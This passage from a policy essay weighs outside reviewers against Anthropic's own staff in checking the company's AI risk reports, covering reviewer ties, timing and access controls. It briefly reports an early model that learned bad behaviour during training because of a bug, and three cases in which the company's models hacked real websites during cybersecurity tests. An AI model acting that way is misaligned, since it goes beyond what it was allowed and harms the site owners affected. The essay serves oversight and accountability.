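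The criteria do not mention former employees of Anthropic or reviewers who would like a job there. AI safety is a small field, and many people qualified to review a risk report have friends or former colleagues at the companies. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties might leave few reviewers who understood the tests. The trust could instead approve two reviewers with different weaknesses, such as a team that knows the company's methods well and a group of biosecurity specialists with no connection to AI safety. Both should read the section on biological weapons, because the policy already lets Anthropic divide a report among reviewers by subject, which may leave each section with only one outside reader.

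### What insiders do better

Employees can act while there is still time to change a model. During the training that led to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a bug caused an early version to learn the bad behaviour in a set of examples instead of learning only to report it. Anthropic noticed, fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the error. An outsider who received a report months later could at most have asked whether the company had handled it properly. Speed also matters after launch. Anthropic contained the contractors' unauthorised use of its models within 90 minutes of learning about it.

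Outside review is slow by comparison. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a reviewer then has 30 days. The August report was already a month out of date when it appeared, which thezvi calls quite a while at the current pace. The company now reviews a new model before deploying it internally, but this review is much shorter than the one before a public launch and consists mostly of discussions among key staff. An outside organisation probably could not take part in every such review unless some of its people worked inside the company, where they would soon have many of the same influences as the staff.

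Insiders sometimes disagree. In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of very low. According to the review by Mythos 5, senior people argued on both sides. That disagreement is useful evidence, and the public knows about it only because Anthropic published the model's comments.

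Insiders seem to lack a reason to look in the right place. According to thezvi, Anthropic re-examined its cybersecurity tests only after incidents at OpenAI, and found three cases in which its models had hacked real websites. In a follow-up letter about these incidents, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) asked which models and period the 141,006 test runs in the company's review covered, whether the three cases were the only ones, and whether anyone had warned Anthropic beforehand. Outsiders can ask these questions without access to the code, but only Anthropic's staff can answer them.

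Before Anthropic approves a risk report, an outside reviewer could, for example, ask for a list of everyone who can access a model without the classifiers, and for the name of the employee who checked the list. She could then test a few randomly chosen entries herself. If Anthropic had arranged such a review in February, someone would at least have had to write down whether the list included contractors.
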